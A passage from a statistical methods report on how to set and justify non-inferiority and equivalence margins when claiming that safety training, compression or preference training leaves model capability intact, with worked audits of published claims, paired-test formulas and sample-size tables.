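| Show-o2, GenEval | 73.0 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 3.70 | 3.8 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 85.0 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 1.90 | 0.9 |

On DPG-Bench, both margins exceed the comparator's entire gain over the original model. A repaired Show-o2 could score 84.5, half a point below the original, and still be within the margin. Being within the margin therefore doesn't show that the repaired model preserves half of that gain.

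The main results hold under a stricter margin. When outside scorers judged one image in 16, the repair beat the comparator outright on both benchmarks and both generators. At one in 32, the lower ends of the four 95% intervals were −1.00, +0.27, −1.62 and −0.36 points, in the order of the table. All four results still pass if the margins are set at half the comparator's gain over the original model, which gives 3.25, 1.05, 1.90 and 0.45 points. The paper also reports non-inferiority at one image in 64, but the lower ends there were −4.30, −1.78, −2.37 and −0.59, so all four would fail the stricter margins.

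Chen and Pan's formula also treats the observed difference between two trained models as exact. The FDA instead used the conservative end of the confidence interval for warfarin's benefit, which protects against setting too wide a margin because an earlier estimate was too high by chance.

### Margins tied to noise

The floor in Chen and Pan's formula guards against a margin too small for the benchmark to resolve, but it can also make a larger loss acceptable when the evaluation is smaller. With a quarter of the prompts, the standard error would roughly double, and the floor for Scale-RAE on DPG-Bench would rise from 1.16 to 2.32 points. This is above the current margin of 2.25, so it would become the new margin.

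Setting the margin from noise alone gives a developer a reason to choose a small benchmark. Suppose the margin is two standard errors of the difference, for a model with 80% accuracy and two independent samples of questions. The margin is then about 5 percentage points with 500 questions per version and about 10 with 125. At the 5% level, an intervention with no effect passes about 64% of the time in both cases, so a larger benchmark makes the standard stricter without increasing power.

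In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) uses a margin of two accuracy points, which he says was set "by the resolution of the measurement, not by a cost". He preregistered it for one comparison and kept it for all later comparisons of accuracy. The study examines models that choose among options supplied by the user and return a probability for each. One aim was to find how many labelled examples Laya, an open-weights model, needs before it is non-inferior to Jev, which is available only as a paid or hosted service. In four domains, the fine-tuned Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 examples, except on the fact-checking dataset LIAR2, where no number he tried was enough.

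Brom uses a two-point margin on the grounds that an accuracy near 95%, measured on 2,000 items, has an interval of about one point on each side, so two points is the smallest margin a paired comparison can show. But that interval is for a single model's accuracy. If exactly one of the two models were right on 4% of the items, the interval for their difference would extend only 0.9 points each way, and the comparison could support a margin closer to one point. The two-point margin also departs from Brom's own definition of a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, because a two-point drop from 95% accuracy means 40% more errors. Brom therefore advises users whose errors have serious consequences to choose a smaller margin, which the analysis scripts accept.

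A margin can also depend on how much individual ratings vary. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested whether a small model was equivalent to GPT-4o mini, using listeners' ratings of sound quality on a five-point scale. It set the margin at 0.25 points and defended this as stricter than a common rule of thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would have allowed 0.44. Under that rule, careless listeners widen the margin, because inconsistent ratings have a larger standard deviation.

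Krishnamachari advises researchers to base the margin on a substantive criterion instead of a round number, and accepts a known noise floor as one such criterion. That is reasonable if the noise is variation that users already experience, such as the difference between two releases that they find interchangeable. But users never experience a benchmark's sampling error, which comes from the evaluation itself. If the sampling error is larger than the loss that matters to users, the developer needs a more precise evaluation.

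### Margins borrowed from medicine

Resemble AI sells a detector of AI-generated speech. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company, tested whether the detector's accuracy depends on what a speaker says or on the speaker's gender, age or region. They used 10,240 recordings, a margin of two points in either direction and a 99% confidence interval. All seven comparisons passed. They do not say when they fixed the margin.

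The paper compares its two-point margin with those of three drug trials: 3.5 points for a blood clot treatment, 8 for antibiotics in children with pneumonia and 12 for HIV drugs. Two points is smaller than all three, but that does not make it strict. An extra eight children in 100 needing more antibiotics may be worth accepting if the others can take less of the drug, but this does not establish how often a detector may misjudge callers from one part of a country. The SPORTIF V trial also had a margin of two points, which was wide enough to allow the loss of warfarin's entire benefit.

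The detector was wrong on 1.7% of recordings, so the two-point margin was larger than its error rate. The error rate was 1.3% for speakers from the eastern United States and 2.3% for those from the west. The difference of 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7, passes the equivalence test, but the interval excludes zero and the error rate is about three-quarters higher for western speakers. If recordings by the same speaker can be treated as independent, the data support a claim that the regional gap is below two points. They contradict the paper's conclusion that accuracy is "indifferent" to region.

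Müller and colleagues also argue that the margin is demanding because random halves of some smaller subsets, with 1,280 recordings each, failed the test. Those failures show that 1,280 recordings per group are too few to support a two-point margin, but they are not evidence about whether a two-point gap would matter to a caller.

### A band that appeared with the results

In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) trained two small language models to rate biological solutions to engineering problems more favourably. They suggest this training could complement other safety methods. To check for lost capability, they ran five standard benchmarks before and after training. They report that all the scores were "well within ±2.5% of baseline" and conclude that training caused no degradation.

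The paper first mentions the band alongside those results. Its statistical methods cover only the models' preference for biological solutions and set no margin for capability, so there is no sign that the authors declared one beforehand. Nine of the ten scores moved by 1.3 points or less. The tenth, Llama's score on the science test ARC-Easy, fell 2.4 points, from 75.3% to 72.9%. This is just inside the band if "2.5% of baseline" means percentage points, but outside it if the phrase means a relative change, because the score fell by 3.2% of its baseline value.

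These scores would not amount to a test even if the band had been declared in advance, because the authors report no intervals for them. When the true loss equals the margin, the observed loss falls inside the band about half the time, so judging by the point estimate alone wrongly clears the model at that rate instead of 5% of the time. The observed change of −2.4 points would pass a margin of 2.5 only if its interval extended no more than 0.1 points below it. With the 2,376 questions in ARC-Easy's standard test set, treating the two scores as independent gives a 90% interval from about −4.5 to −0.3 points, and pairing the answers could not plausibly narrow it enough.

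*The Organization of Inference* (2026) compared success rates on 40 tasks, using a margin of ten points that had been recorded in an internal protocol but has no documented rationale. Two analyses gave losses of 10.00 and 9.58 points. The second estimate is inside the margin, but it failed the equivalence test, with a p value of 0.471 against a threshold of 0.05.

Choosing a margin after seeing the results is less of a problem if the paper says so and publishes the intervals. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of tool-using models, a reviewer suggested a margin of seven points after the authors had seen the outcomes. All five 98% intervals fell within that margin. *PRISM* calls the analysis exploratory and says that nobody has established seven points as negligible.

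Point estimates are more useful for flagging possible problems. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) flag any model whose capability falls by more than five points while its misbehaviour increases, because the apparent misbehaviour may partly reflect lost competence. They give no reason for choosing five points, but a flag only prompts a closer look. The absence of a flag does not show that a model has kept its capability.

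### Bounds computed from the data

Some authors avoid choosing a margin by calculating the smallest one their data would satisfy. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer model replaces the one that scores research proposals. They tested whether giving both versions the same background facts would bring their scores closer together. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, and the 90% interval fits inside ±0.143, so they can rule out effects of 0.143 or more at the 5% level.

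Zhang and Yang call this figure an exclusion bound and distinguish it from a declaration of equivalence, which requires a margin chosen beforehand. Even a small or noisy study produces an exclusion bound, so a bound cannot fail in the way a test can. In a separate experiment, they tested whether a short list of each proposal's known defects would narrow the gap. A repeat on a third pair of models used only 33 proposals and gave a bound of 0.427. They say readers should treat a result as inconclusive when its bound is wider than any defensible margin.

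*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses the same method for a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, in which even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. It explains that reporting the tightest margin means the researchers don't have to choose one. For a difference d̂ with standard error SE, that margin, the equivalence bound, is |d̂| + 1.645 × SE at the 5% level. In the earlier example of a one-point drop on 500 questions, it is 1 + 1.645 × 2.55, or about 5.2 points, so a developer could truthfully report that the loss is smaller than 5.2 points. The calculation does not show whether a loss of that size would be negligible.

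### Grounds that refer to users

The most direct basis for a margin is the harm that a loss of accuracy would cause. Suppose a company uses a model to handle 10,000 support requests a month, and an employee needs 15 minutes to repair each failure. Each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 100 failures, or 25 hours of work, a month. If the company would accept 50 extra hours a month in return for a safeguard, its margin is two points. If each failure sent a wrong payment that took two hours to reverse, the margin for the same 50 hours would be a quarter of a point.

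This calculation requires the benchmark to resemble the work. We don't know how many more support requests would fail for each point lost on a mathematics test, so developers who use this approach should draw test questions from real tasks where they can. They should also consider the users who would lose most, because the average loss can be small even when the loss in one kind of work is large.

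When a developer cannot estimate harm directly, it can compare the loss with the gain between model generations. Suppose the previous model scored 74% and its successor, released six months later, scores 80%. A safety intervention that lowers the score by three points reverses half of that gain, or about three months of progress. The developer can set the margin by deciding what share of the gain users would accept losing. If the score rose only from 97% to 98%, half the gain is half a point, so the margin shrinks as scores approach the maximum. The main risk, which Chen and Pan's results show, is that a weak starting point inflates the gain. The developer should therefore measure the gain from the model that users actually had.

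A developer who advertises a two-point gain as an improvement cannot consistently call a two-point loss negligible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem in its own method. It tested equivalence with a margin of five points, which is also the size at which it would count a difference as a real effect. A result could therefore pass the equivalence test without ruling out an effect of almost five points.

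A developer can also choose a margin by asking what loss would make it withdraw the intervention. If the people responsible for the release would withdraw a classifier over a two-point loss, a test with a three-point margin cannot settle whether to keep it. It is better to ask them before the evaluation, because people find it easier to excuse a four-point loss once the product is ready to ship.

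The withdrawal point depends on how much harm the intervention prevents, so it may be far above the loss users would consider negligible. A developer might be right to keep a safeguard against biological weapons that lowers capability by five points, but it should then say that the safeguard justifies a loss of up to five points. To claim that users lose nothing important, the developer would need the smaller margin, which is based on harm to users.

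### Whether every margin is arbitrary

None of these grounds yields a unique margin. No fact makes a loss of 2.9 points acceptable and a loss of 3.1 unacceptable, yet the verdict can depend on which margin is chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of designs for models that route each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. Five pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the measure of prediction error, and all ten are equivalent with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05.

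The ordinary significance test does not avoid this difficulty. It treats a difference of zero as the only one that matters, which almost nobody believes, and the sample size determines which losses it detects. Declaring a margin at least lets others dispute the judgement. Reasoning about the margin also narrows the choice considerably. Researchers cannot justify 2.9 over 3.1 this way, but they can reject a margin that would let a repaired image generator score below the original, or one larger than a detector's entire error rate.

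Readers who disagree with a margin can apply their own if the paper gives the interval. A reader who accepts at most one extra point lost to steering can conclude that Bhandari and Wade's pooled 8-bit result passes for those three models on average, because the upper end of its interval is +0.7. A reader who would tolerate a one-point regional gap in the speech detector can't reach a conclusion, because the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. Readers can't apply their own margin to Northen and Wang's results, because the paper gives only scores.

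A careful buyer writes down the required margin before opening the report, just as the author should set a margin before seeing the results. The developer still has to declare its own margin, because it must decide how many questions to run and whether to release the model before any reader sees the interval.

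## An audit of claims that compressed models match their originals

Once a developer has chosen a margin, it has to run enough questions to rule out a loss of that size, and readers need the data to check the result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and is not a safety intervention, but in both cases someone changes a model and claims that it lost nothing important.

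### What the sixteen claims left out

Singh chose three kinds of source in advance: papers that introduce compression methods, official pages for compressed models, and documentation from companies whose software runs these models. A claim qualified if the prose or a table caption described benchmark quality with a listed phrase, such as "near-lossless" or "negligible". This gave 17 claims. A later check excluded one because its recorded quotation came from a table cell and did not appear in the source's prose.

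None of the remaining 16 sources declared a numerical margin. Ten made the claim only in words. The other six gave a number, but it was always a measured result, such as the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. None released question-by-question results for the benchmarks behind its claim, so an outside reader could not run a paired test of any of the claims. Three released such results for other benchmarks.

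Singh then applied a margin of two percentage points to see whether the evaluations were large enough. Singh could not assess five claims, mostly because the source omitted the sample size or the baseline score. Ten of the other 11 claims were tested on enough questions. The exception was in the paper on GPTQ, a widely used compression method, which used 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010. That estimate uses a discordance rate taken from other models, because no source reported its own.

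Most of these evaluations were therefore large enough, and the main failure was in reporting. However, Singh pooled the questions from all the benchmarks behind a claim, and an evaluation can have enough questions to support a claim about the average but too few to support one about any single benchmark.

For ten days, Singh reported four undersized evaluations instead of one, having treated the largest drop each source reported as that source's margin. Singh withdrew the count because a developer who measures a difference of 0.15 points doesn't necessarily consider a larger one unacceptable.

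The audit does not show that any claim is false, and 16 claims are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Five of them come from one company, Red Hat. Two language-model sessions extracted the details from the sources, and Singh resolved the differences between their outputs, but no second person checked the result.

### How many answers change when the score does not

If a compressed model misses 50 questions that the original answered correctly and correctly answers 50 that the original missed, its score stays the same, but the discordance rate counts all 100. Singh, who calls this rate churn, measured it in 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one benchmark or part of one. Of these, 1,398 came from the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and mostly involved volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023. The other 309 came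 from Red Hat's evaluations of newer models. Singh counted a question only if both versions had received exactly the same prompt. In 36 further cases, the two versions had no questions in common, so their published scores could not be paired.

The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. The two versions had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

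The ratio of five depends partly on test length, so it is not a fixed property of compression. Most of the comparisons cover a single subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and an average of about 250 questions in each. With that many questions and 12% discordance, two equally accurate versions would typically differ by about 1.5 points by chance. A longer test would shrink this chance difference but leave the discordance rate roughly unchanged.

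Short tests also leave most comparisons unresolved. At the two-point margin, Singh's test showed equivalence in 4.9% of the leaderboard comparisons and 17.2% of Red Hat's. The data showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference in 69% of the leaderboard comparisons and 78% of Red Hat's.

### The variance of a paired difference

The discordance rate determines how precisely a paired comparison measures the net difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) published the counts needed to show this in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, once with its attention calculations at the usual 16-bit precision and once with them at 8-bit.

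| | 8-bit version right | 8-bit version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 1,042 | 13,512 |

Each question scores −1 if only the original version answered it correctly, +1 if only the new version did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The average score is the observed difference, (1,042 − 1,241)/25,282, or −0.79 percentage points.

Now let L be the probability of a loss and G the probability of a gain. The true difference is d = G − L. Squaring the scores turns every −1 into +1, so the average squared score is the discordance rate, D = G + L. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

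variance per question = D − d², and SE = √((D − d²)/n).

For two similar models, d² is negligible. Here D is 0.0903 and d² is about 0.00006, so the standard error is close to √(D/n), or 0.19 points.

Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of 0.44 points. The drop is then 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the paired calculation, the drop is 4.2 standard errors. The independent calculation overstates the uncertainty because it ignores that both versions get mostly the same questions right or wrong.

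### How many questions a margin requires

A non-inferiority test succeeds if the observed difference plus the margin exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level. If the true difference is zero, the test has 80% power when the margin equals z_α + z_power standard errors, with z_power = 0.842. Substituting √(D/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives the formula Singh uses:

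n = ((z_α + z_power) × √D / m)².

In Singh's data, the median discordance rate on MMLU is 0.14. A margin of two points therefore requires (2.486 × √0.14 / 0.02)², or 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the requirement to 8,656.

An analysis that ignores the pairing uses 2p(1 − p) in place of D, where p is the baseline's accuracy. At 49%, the median MMLU baseline accuracy in the data, this raises the number of questions needed for a two-point margin from 2,164 to 7,727. A developer who ran 2,164 questions but analysed the scores as independent would have about a 27% chance of passing instead of 80%.

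Singh presents the formula as giving the number of questions required for TOST, the equivalence test. Its Appendix E.1 correctly uses the one-sided critical value of 1.645 but does not adjust the power term for having two tests. With a true difference of zero and 2,164 questions, each test fails 20% of the time. TOST needs both to pass, and they do not fail together, so it succeeds only about 60% of the time. For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which raises z_power to 1.282 and the requirement to 2,998 questions.

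The published figures are therefore right for a developer who claims there is no unacceptable loss, but about 28% too low for one who claims that the score is unchanged. With this correction, the GPTQ paper's evaluation would be too small to test equivalence even if its discordance rate were at the lower quartile of the comparisons used to estimate it. The other ten evaluations would still be large enough.

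The next table lists the requirements for four benchmarks at a two-point margin, using Singh's median discordance rates. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MuSR has reasoning problems set in short stories.

| Benchmark | Discordance rate | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Non-inferiority, ignoring pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 719 | 7,617 |
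| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,671 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 | 7,727 |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, which at this discordance rate is enough to show non-inferiority with a two-point margin but not equivalence. Showing non-inferiority on GPQA with a one-point margin would require 2,993 questions, but the set Kübler and colleagues used has 1,192.

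Singh points out that GPQA is harder than MMLU yet needs fewer questions, and concludes that the number needed depends on discordance rather than difficulty. The formula supports this, but the two benchmarks are a poor illustration. Judging by the counts, all the MMLU comparisons come from the older leaderboard archive and all the GPQA ones from Red Hat's newer models, which have about a third as much discordance overall. Kübler and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, in which a single 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B had a discordance rate of 7.6% on GPQA and 18.9% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

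These rates may not apply to safety interventions. Safety training and compression change a model in different ways, and current models score far above 49% on MMLU. If both versions score 90%, for example, the discordance rate cannot exceed 20%. A developer should estimate the rate from a pilot on its own two versions. It should declare the margin before the pilot, because afterward it will know which version scored higher.

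Random sampling of answers adds discordance. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified model at a temperature of 0.3, which makes its answers vary, about 20% of its scores flipped each time. At that rate, a two-point non-inferiority test would need about 3,100 questions even if the intervention had no effect.

All these figures assume a true difference of zero. If the intervention causes a small, acceptable loss, the test has to distinguish that loss from the margin. The denominator of the formula becomes m + d, where d is negative for a loss. The next table shows the effect for a two-point margin and a discordance rate of 0.14, with results rounded to the nearest ten.

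| True difference, in points | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1,380 | 3,910 |
| 0 | 2,160 | 3,000 |
| −0.5 | 3,850 | 3,910 |
| −1.0 | 8,650 | 8,650 |
| −1.5 | 34,570 | 34,570 |

A 1.5-point loss is within the margin, but MMLU's 14,042 questions are too few to show this reliably. A developer who expects a one-point loss but chooses a sample size that assumes no loss would run 2,164 questions and have only about a 34% chance of passing.

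### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon address the opposite problem, showing that a model has become worse. They use a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. If two versions are equally accurate, each question on which they disagree is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The p value is the chance, in that case, of getting at least the observed number of losses. It is about 0.02 for 15 losses among 20 disagreements, and about 0.00002 for the 1,241 losses among 2,283 disagreements in the 8-bit example.

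They first checked the test on four changes that should not affect accuracy: a second run, different software, a single processor instead of eight, and older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores still flipped because small rounding errors can change a generated answer, so some discordance is normal even when the model is unchanged. The test flagged none of the four changes.

The smallest loss they report as significant is about 0.3 points, in the larger model Llama-3.3 70B with 8-bit attention. It had 453 losses and 395 gains in 20,282 questions (p = 0.025). This is weak evidence, because they tested 13 versions that could have lost accuracy, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Their evidence for losses of 0.6 and 0.8 points in other versions is much stronger.

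The next table shows the results of both kinds of test for five of their comparisons, with a one-point margin for non-inferiority. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Lost / gained | Difference, in points (90% interval) | McNemar p value | Non-inferior at one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 8-bit model | 1,095 / 1,106 | +0.04 (−0.26 to +0.35) | 0.60 | Shown |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 1,241 / 1,042 | −0.79 (−1.10 to −0.48) | 0.00002 | Not shown |
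| 70B, 8-bit model | 346 / 306 | −0.20 (−0.40 to +0.01) | 0.06 | Shown |
| 70B, 8-bit attention | 453 / 395 | −0.29 (−0.52 to −0.05) | 0.025 | Shown |
| 8B, 4-bit model, MuSR only | 37 / 34 | −0.40 (−2.23 to +1.44) | 0.41 | Not shown |

The 70B model with 8-bit attention shows a loss but is still non-inferior. The 8B model with 8-bit attention is clearly worse than its original, yet it would be non-inferior with a two-point margin. On MuSR alone, McNemar's test detects no loss in the 4-bit model, although that model lost 1.7 points across all the benchmarks (p far below 0.001). MuSR's 756 questions were too few to detect the loss or to rule out a loss of two points.

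Like any ordinary significance test, McNemar's test has no margin, so with enough questions it detects losses that no user would notice. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a detected loss may still be worth using because it is cheaper, and that one that narrowly passes the test may still be slightly worse.

Testing for a difference is the right way to find faults. In one case, a 4-bit version of the 70B model lost 39 points, which the researchers attribute to a bug in the software that ran it. A developer can run McNemar's test after every software update to catch such failures. To tell users that an intervention lowers scores by less than two points, the developer needs to test whether the loss is smaller than that margin.

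Neither detecting a loss nor ruling one out inherently needs more data than the other. At a discordance rate of 0.14 and 80% power, detecting a two-point loss takes about 2,164 questions with a one-sided test, the same as a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, and about 2,750 with a two-sided test. Certifying equivalence within two points takes 2,998 when the power of TOST is calculated correctly. Singh states the opposite, that detection needs more questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin.

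The two tasks also differ in which questions a developer can leave out. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to flip, since they take time to run and contribute nothing to McNemar's test. They ran the baseline ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that 5,604 of its 12,032 questions never flipped. Dropping them almost halved the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit compression caused.

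This shortcut is useful for finding damage, but the developer should use the full benchmark to show that the damage is small. A two-point loss on the full benchmark becomes nearly four points on half of it, so the developer would have to rescale the margin. Part of the loss could also be in the 356 flips that the shortened benchmark misses.

Some compression researchers now test for non-inferiority and equivalence directly. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, compared 24 compressed and uncompressed coding models on 542 programming tasks. One comparison was between a model with 3 billion parameters stored at about 5 bits each and a model with 7 billion at about 3 bits. The smaller model solved 48 tasks that the larger one failed, and the larger solved 45 that the smaller one failed.

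The smaller model scored 0.55 points higher, with a 90% interval for the difference from −2.40 to +3.51. With a margin of three points, the study showed non-inferiority but not equivalence. At a discordance rate of 17%, the interval extends almost three points each way, so the study could have shown equivalence only if the models had tied exactly. For 80% power, it would have needed about 1,180 tasks to test non-inferiority and 1,630 to test equivalence. Patodiya chose the margin after seeing the data, but disclosed this and released the result for every task.

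### The five-line standard and the scoring rule

To prevent the gaps found in the audit, Singh proposes that every claim of equal performance should come with five things:

1. a declared margin;
2. a paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. the discordance rate beside the net difference;
4. the number of questions used and the number required;
5. the result for each question.

A developer who claims only that there is no unacceptable loss can use a non-inferiority test instead of the equivalence test. The five lines cover only the models the developer tested, and another training run could give a different result. They also omit the scoring rule, although Singh's experiments show that it can matter more than compression.

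The standard GSM8K evaluation has two rules for extracting the final answer from a response. The strict rule requires a number after a fixed marker. Qwen2.5-1.5B often put a dollar sign before the number, and the strict rule rejected those answers. It discarded 617 of 1,000 responses, 336 of which counted as correct with a more flexible extractor. Changing the rule raised the reported accuracy on the same responses from 0.232 to 0.566.

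Other settings also had large effects, though smaller ones. Removing the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points and raised the MMLU score by 4.5. These figures come from testing one small model on sets of only 200 and 400 questions, so they show that the problem can be serious but not how common it is.

A scoring rule can distort a comparison even if the developer applies it to both versions. If safety training led a model to write "$18" instead of "18", the strict rule would make it look as if the model had lost much of its mathematical ability, and the drop in score would be highly significant in a paired test. If safety training instead made the model follow the required format more closely, the resulting gain in score could hide a real loss of ability.

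An answer-parsing rule that fails on both versions makes them look more alike, as in the earlier example of a script that could not read one answer in five. Kübler and colleagues left a mathematics benchmark out of their 70B comparisons because a parsing mismatch gave even the baseline a score near zero. If they had kept it, two versions with near-zero scores would have agreed on almost every question and passed a test with almost any margin.

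Developers can catch these errors by counting the responses from each version that the scoring rule cannot parse and checking a sample of those it marks wrong. Outside readers need the full responses to do the same, because a file of right and wrong marks would not show which marks were mistaken.

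## Preference training measured on many benchmarks at once

Singh judged each compression claim by its total number of questions, which suits a claim about the average score. That approach is less suited to preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Developers use preference training to make models safer and more helpful, and they often report its effect on capability over dozens of benchmarks. "No cost" can then mean no loss on average, no loss on any benchmark, or no loss on the benchmarks the developer chooses to name, and these claims need different tests.

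### Early measurements of the cost

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to give answers with a high predicted rank. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the training lowered scores on several public language tests. The researchers worried that this loss of capability, known as an alignment tax, would give people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

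Their remedy was to mix in pretraining updates, so that the model continued training on next-word prediction, with the kind of text GPT-3 had learned from, while it learned from preferences. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. In a small model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not undo the performance losses.

The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

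| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training alone | With pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The final model averages 1.6 points above GPT-3 across these five tests and three others in the paper, even though translation fell by 3.2 points and DROP by 1.9. The gain depends on RTE, which has only 277 questions. Without RTE, the final model averages 0.3 points below GPT-3.

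The result also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 even with the pretraining updates, which recovered only about two of the 14 points lost in preference training. The abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" does not fit that result. Ouyang and colleagues also used DROP and SQuADv2 to choose the weight on the pretraining updates, so recovery on those two tests is weaker evidence than recovery on tests they had not used for that choice.

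A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after preference training on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the training did not substantially alter capability. It left out free-response questions because its way of collecting those answers probably favored the model better at following instructions.

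Of the 28 scores, 13 rose and 15 fell. The changes ranged from −13.3 points in microeconomics to +13.4 in chemistry, both on Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students. Most of the exams are short. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four fewer correct answers. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent samples, chance alone could explain changes of this size. The results are also compatible with real losses of ten points or more on some exams.

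The average is much more precise. The same calculation gives a 90% interval from about −2.1 to +2.8 points, which would meet a margin of three points but not two. The average weights every exam equally, so a question on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, counts 43 times as much as a question on the medical exam, which has 1,080. Weighting every question equally instead turns the gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2. With exams weighted equally, a 30-point loss on one exam would lower the average by only 1.1 points, well within its interval.

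### A 30-point loss on one task

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found a loss of that size. The study concerns answers about company filings, not safety, but it uses a common form of preference training called direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate model to predict rankings. Yuan added a term to the training objective that keeps the preferred answers likely, and trained an open-weight model with about four billion parameters on 549 pairs of answers. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version with the figures and dates removed. In the other 171, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong one.

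Yuan trained the model eight times with different random seeds and tested each version on three tasks of 160 questions. In the extraction task, the model had to pull a company's stock symbol, a section name and a date out of a passage. In the JSON task, it had to write a structured request to the right tool, and in the routing task, it had to reply with one of five labels for the type of query.

Yuan set the margin at five percentage points in either direction before the main study and described it as a matter of judgement. To pass, a task needed two 90% intervals inside the margin, one based on variation between training runs and the other on variation between questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to fall within the margin. Changes and intervals in the table are in percentage points of accuracy.

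| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval from runs | Interval from questions | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Shown |
| JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Contradicted |

The JSON task failed narrowly because its losses were concentrated in a few questions. Across the eight runs, the model got 45 previously correct answers wrong, and 28 of them came from five questions. A different set of questions could therefore have given a noticeably different loss. The error rate rose almost fourfold, from 1.25% to 4.8%, so the change is also larger than it looks in percentage points.

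In routing, every run lost at least 16.9 points. The trained models sometimes invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", but more often chose a valid but wrong label.

The average change across the three tasks is −11.4 points, which is not representative of any of them. If Yuan had also tested 25 tasks on which nothing changed, the average would have been −1.2 points, which would have passed a test with a two-point margin if the evaluation were large enough.

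Two of the eight runs repeated pilot runs that Yuan had already seen, but excluding them does not change the verdicts. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its short labels are least like the long answers that training rewarded, but acknowledges that three tasks are too few to establish this. Extraction may have held up because at least 81 of its 160 questions used a company and filing section that also appeared in the preference data.

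*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why capability losses differ between tasks. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the model's internal activations. The rate of loss for a capability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction, so it is zero when the two are at right angles and grows as they align. Young notes that earlier findings fit the theory but do not count as evidence for it, because other theories of the trade-off would fit them too. Developers have to measure many tasks until someone can predict which ones will show losses.

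### What accuracy leaves out

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful if users can no longer tell when to trust it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The analyst sorts N answers into groups B₁ to B_M by confidence and computes

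ECE = Σ (|B_i| / N) × |accuracy in B_i − average confidence in B_i|.

If a model gave all its answers with 90% confidence and got half of them right, its calibration error would be 0.40.

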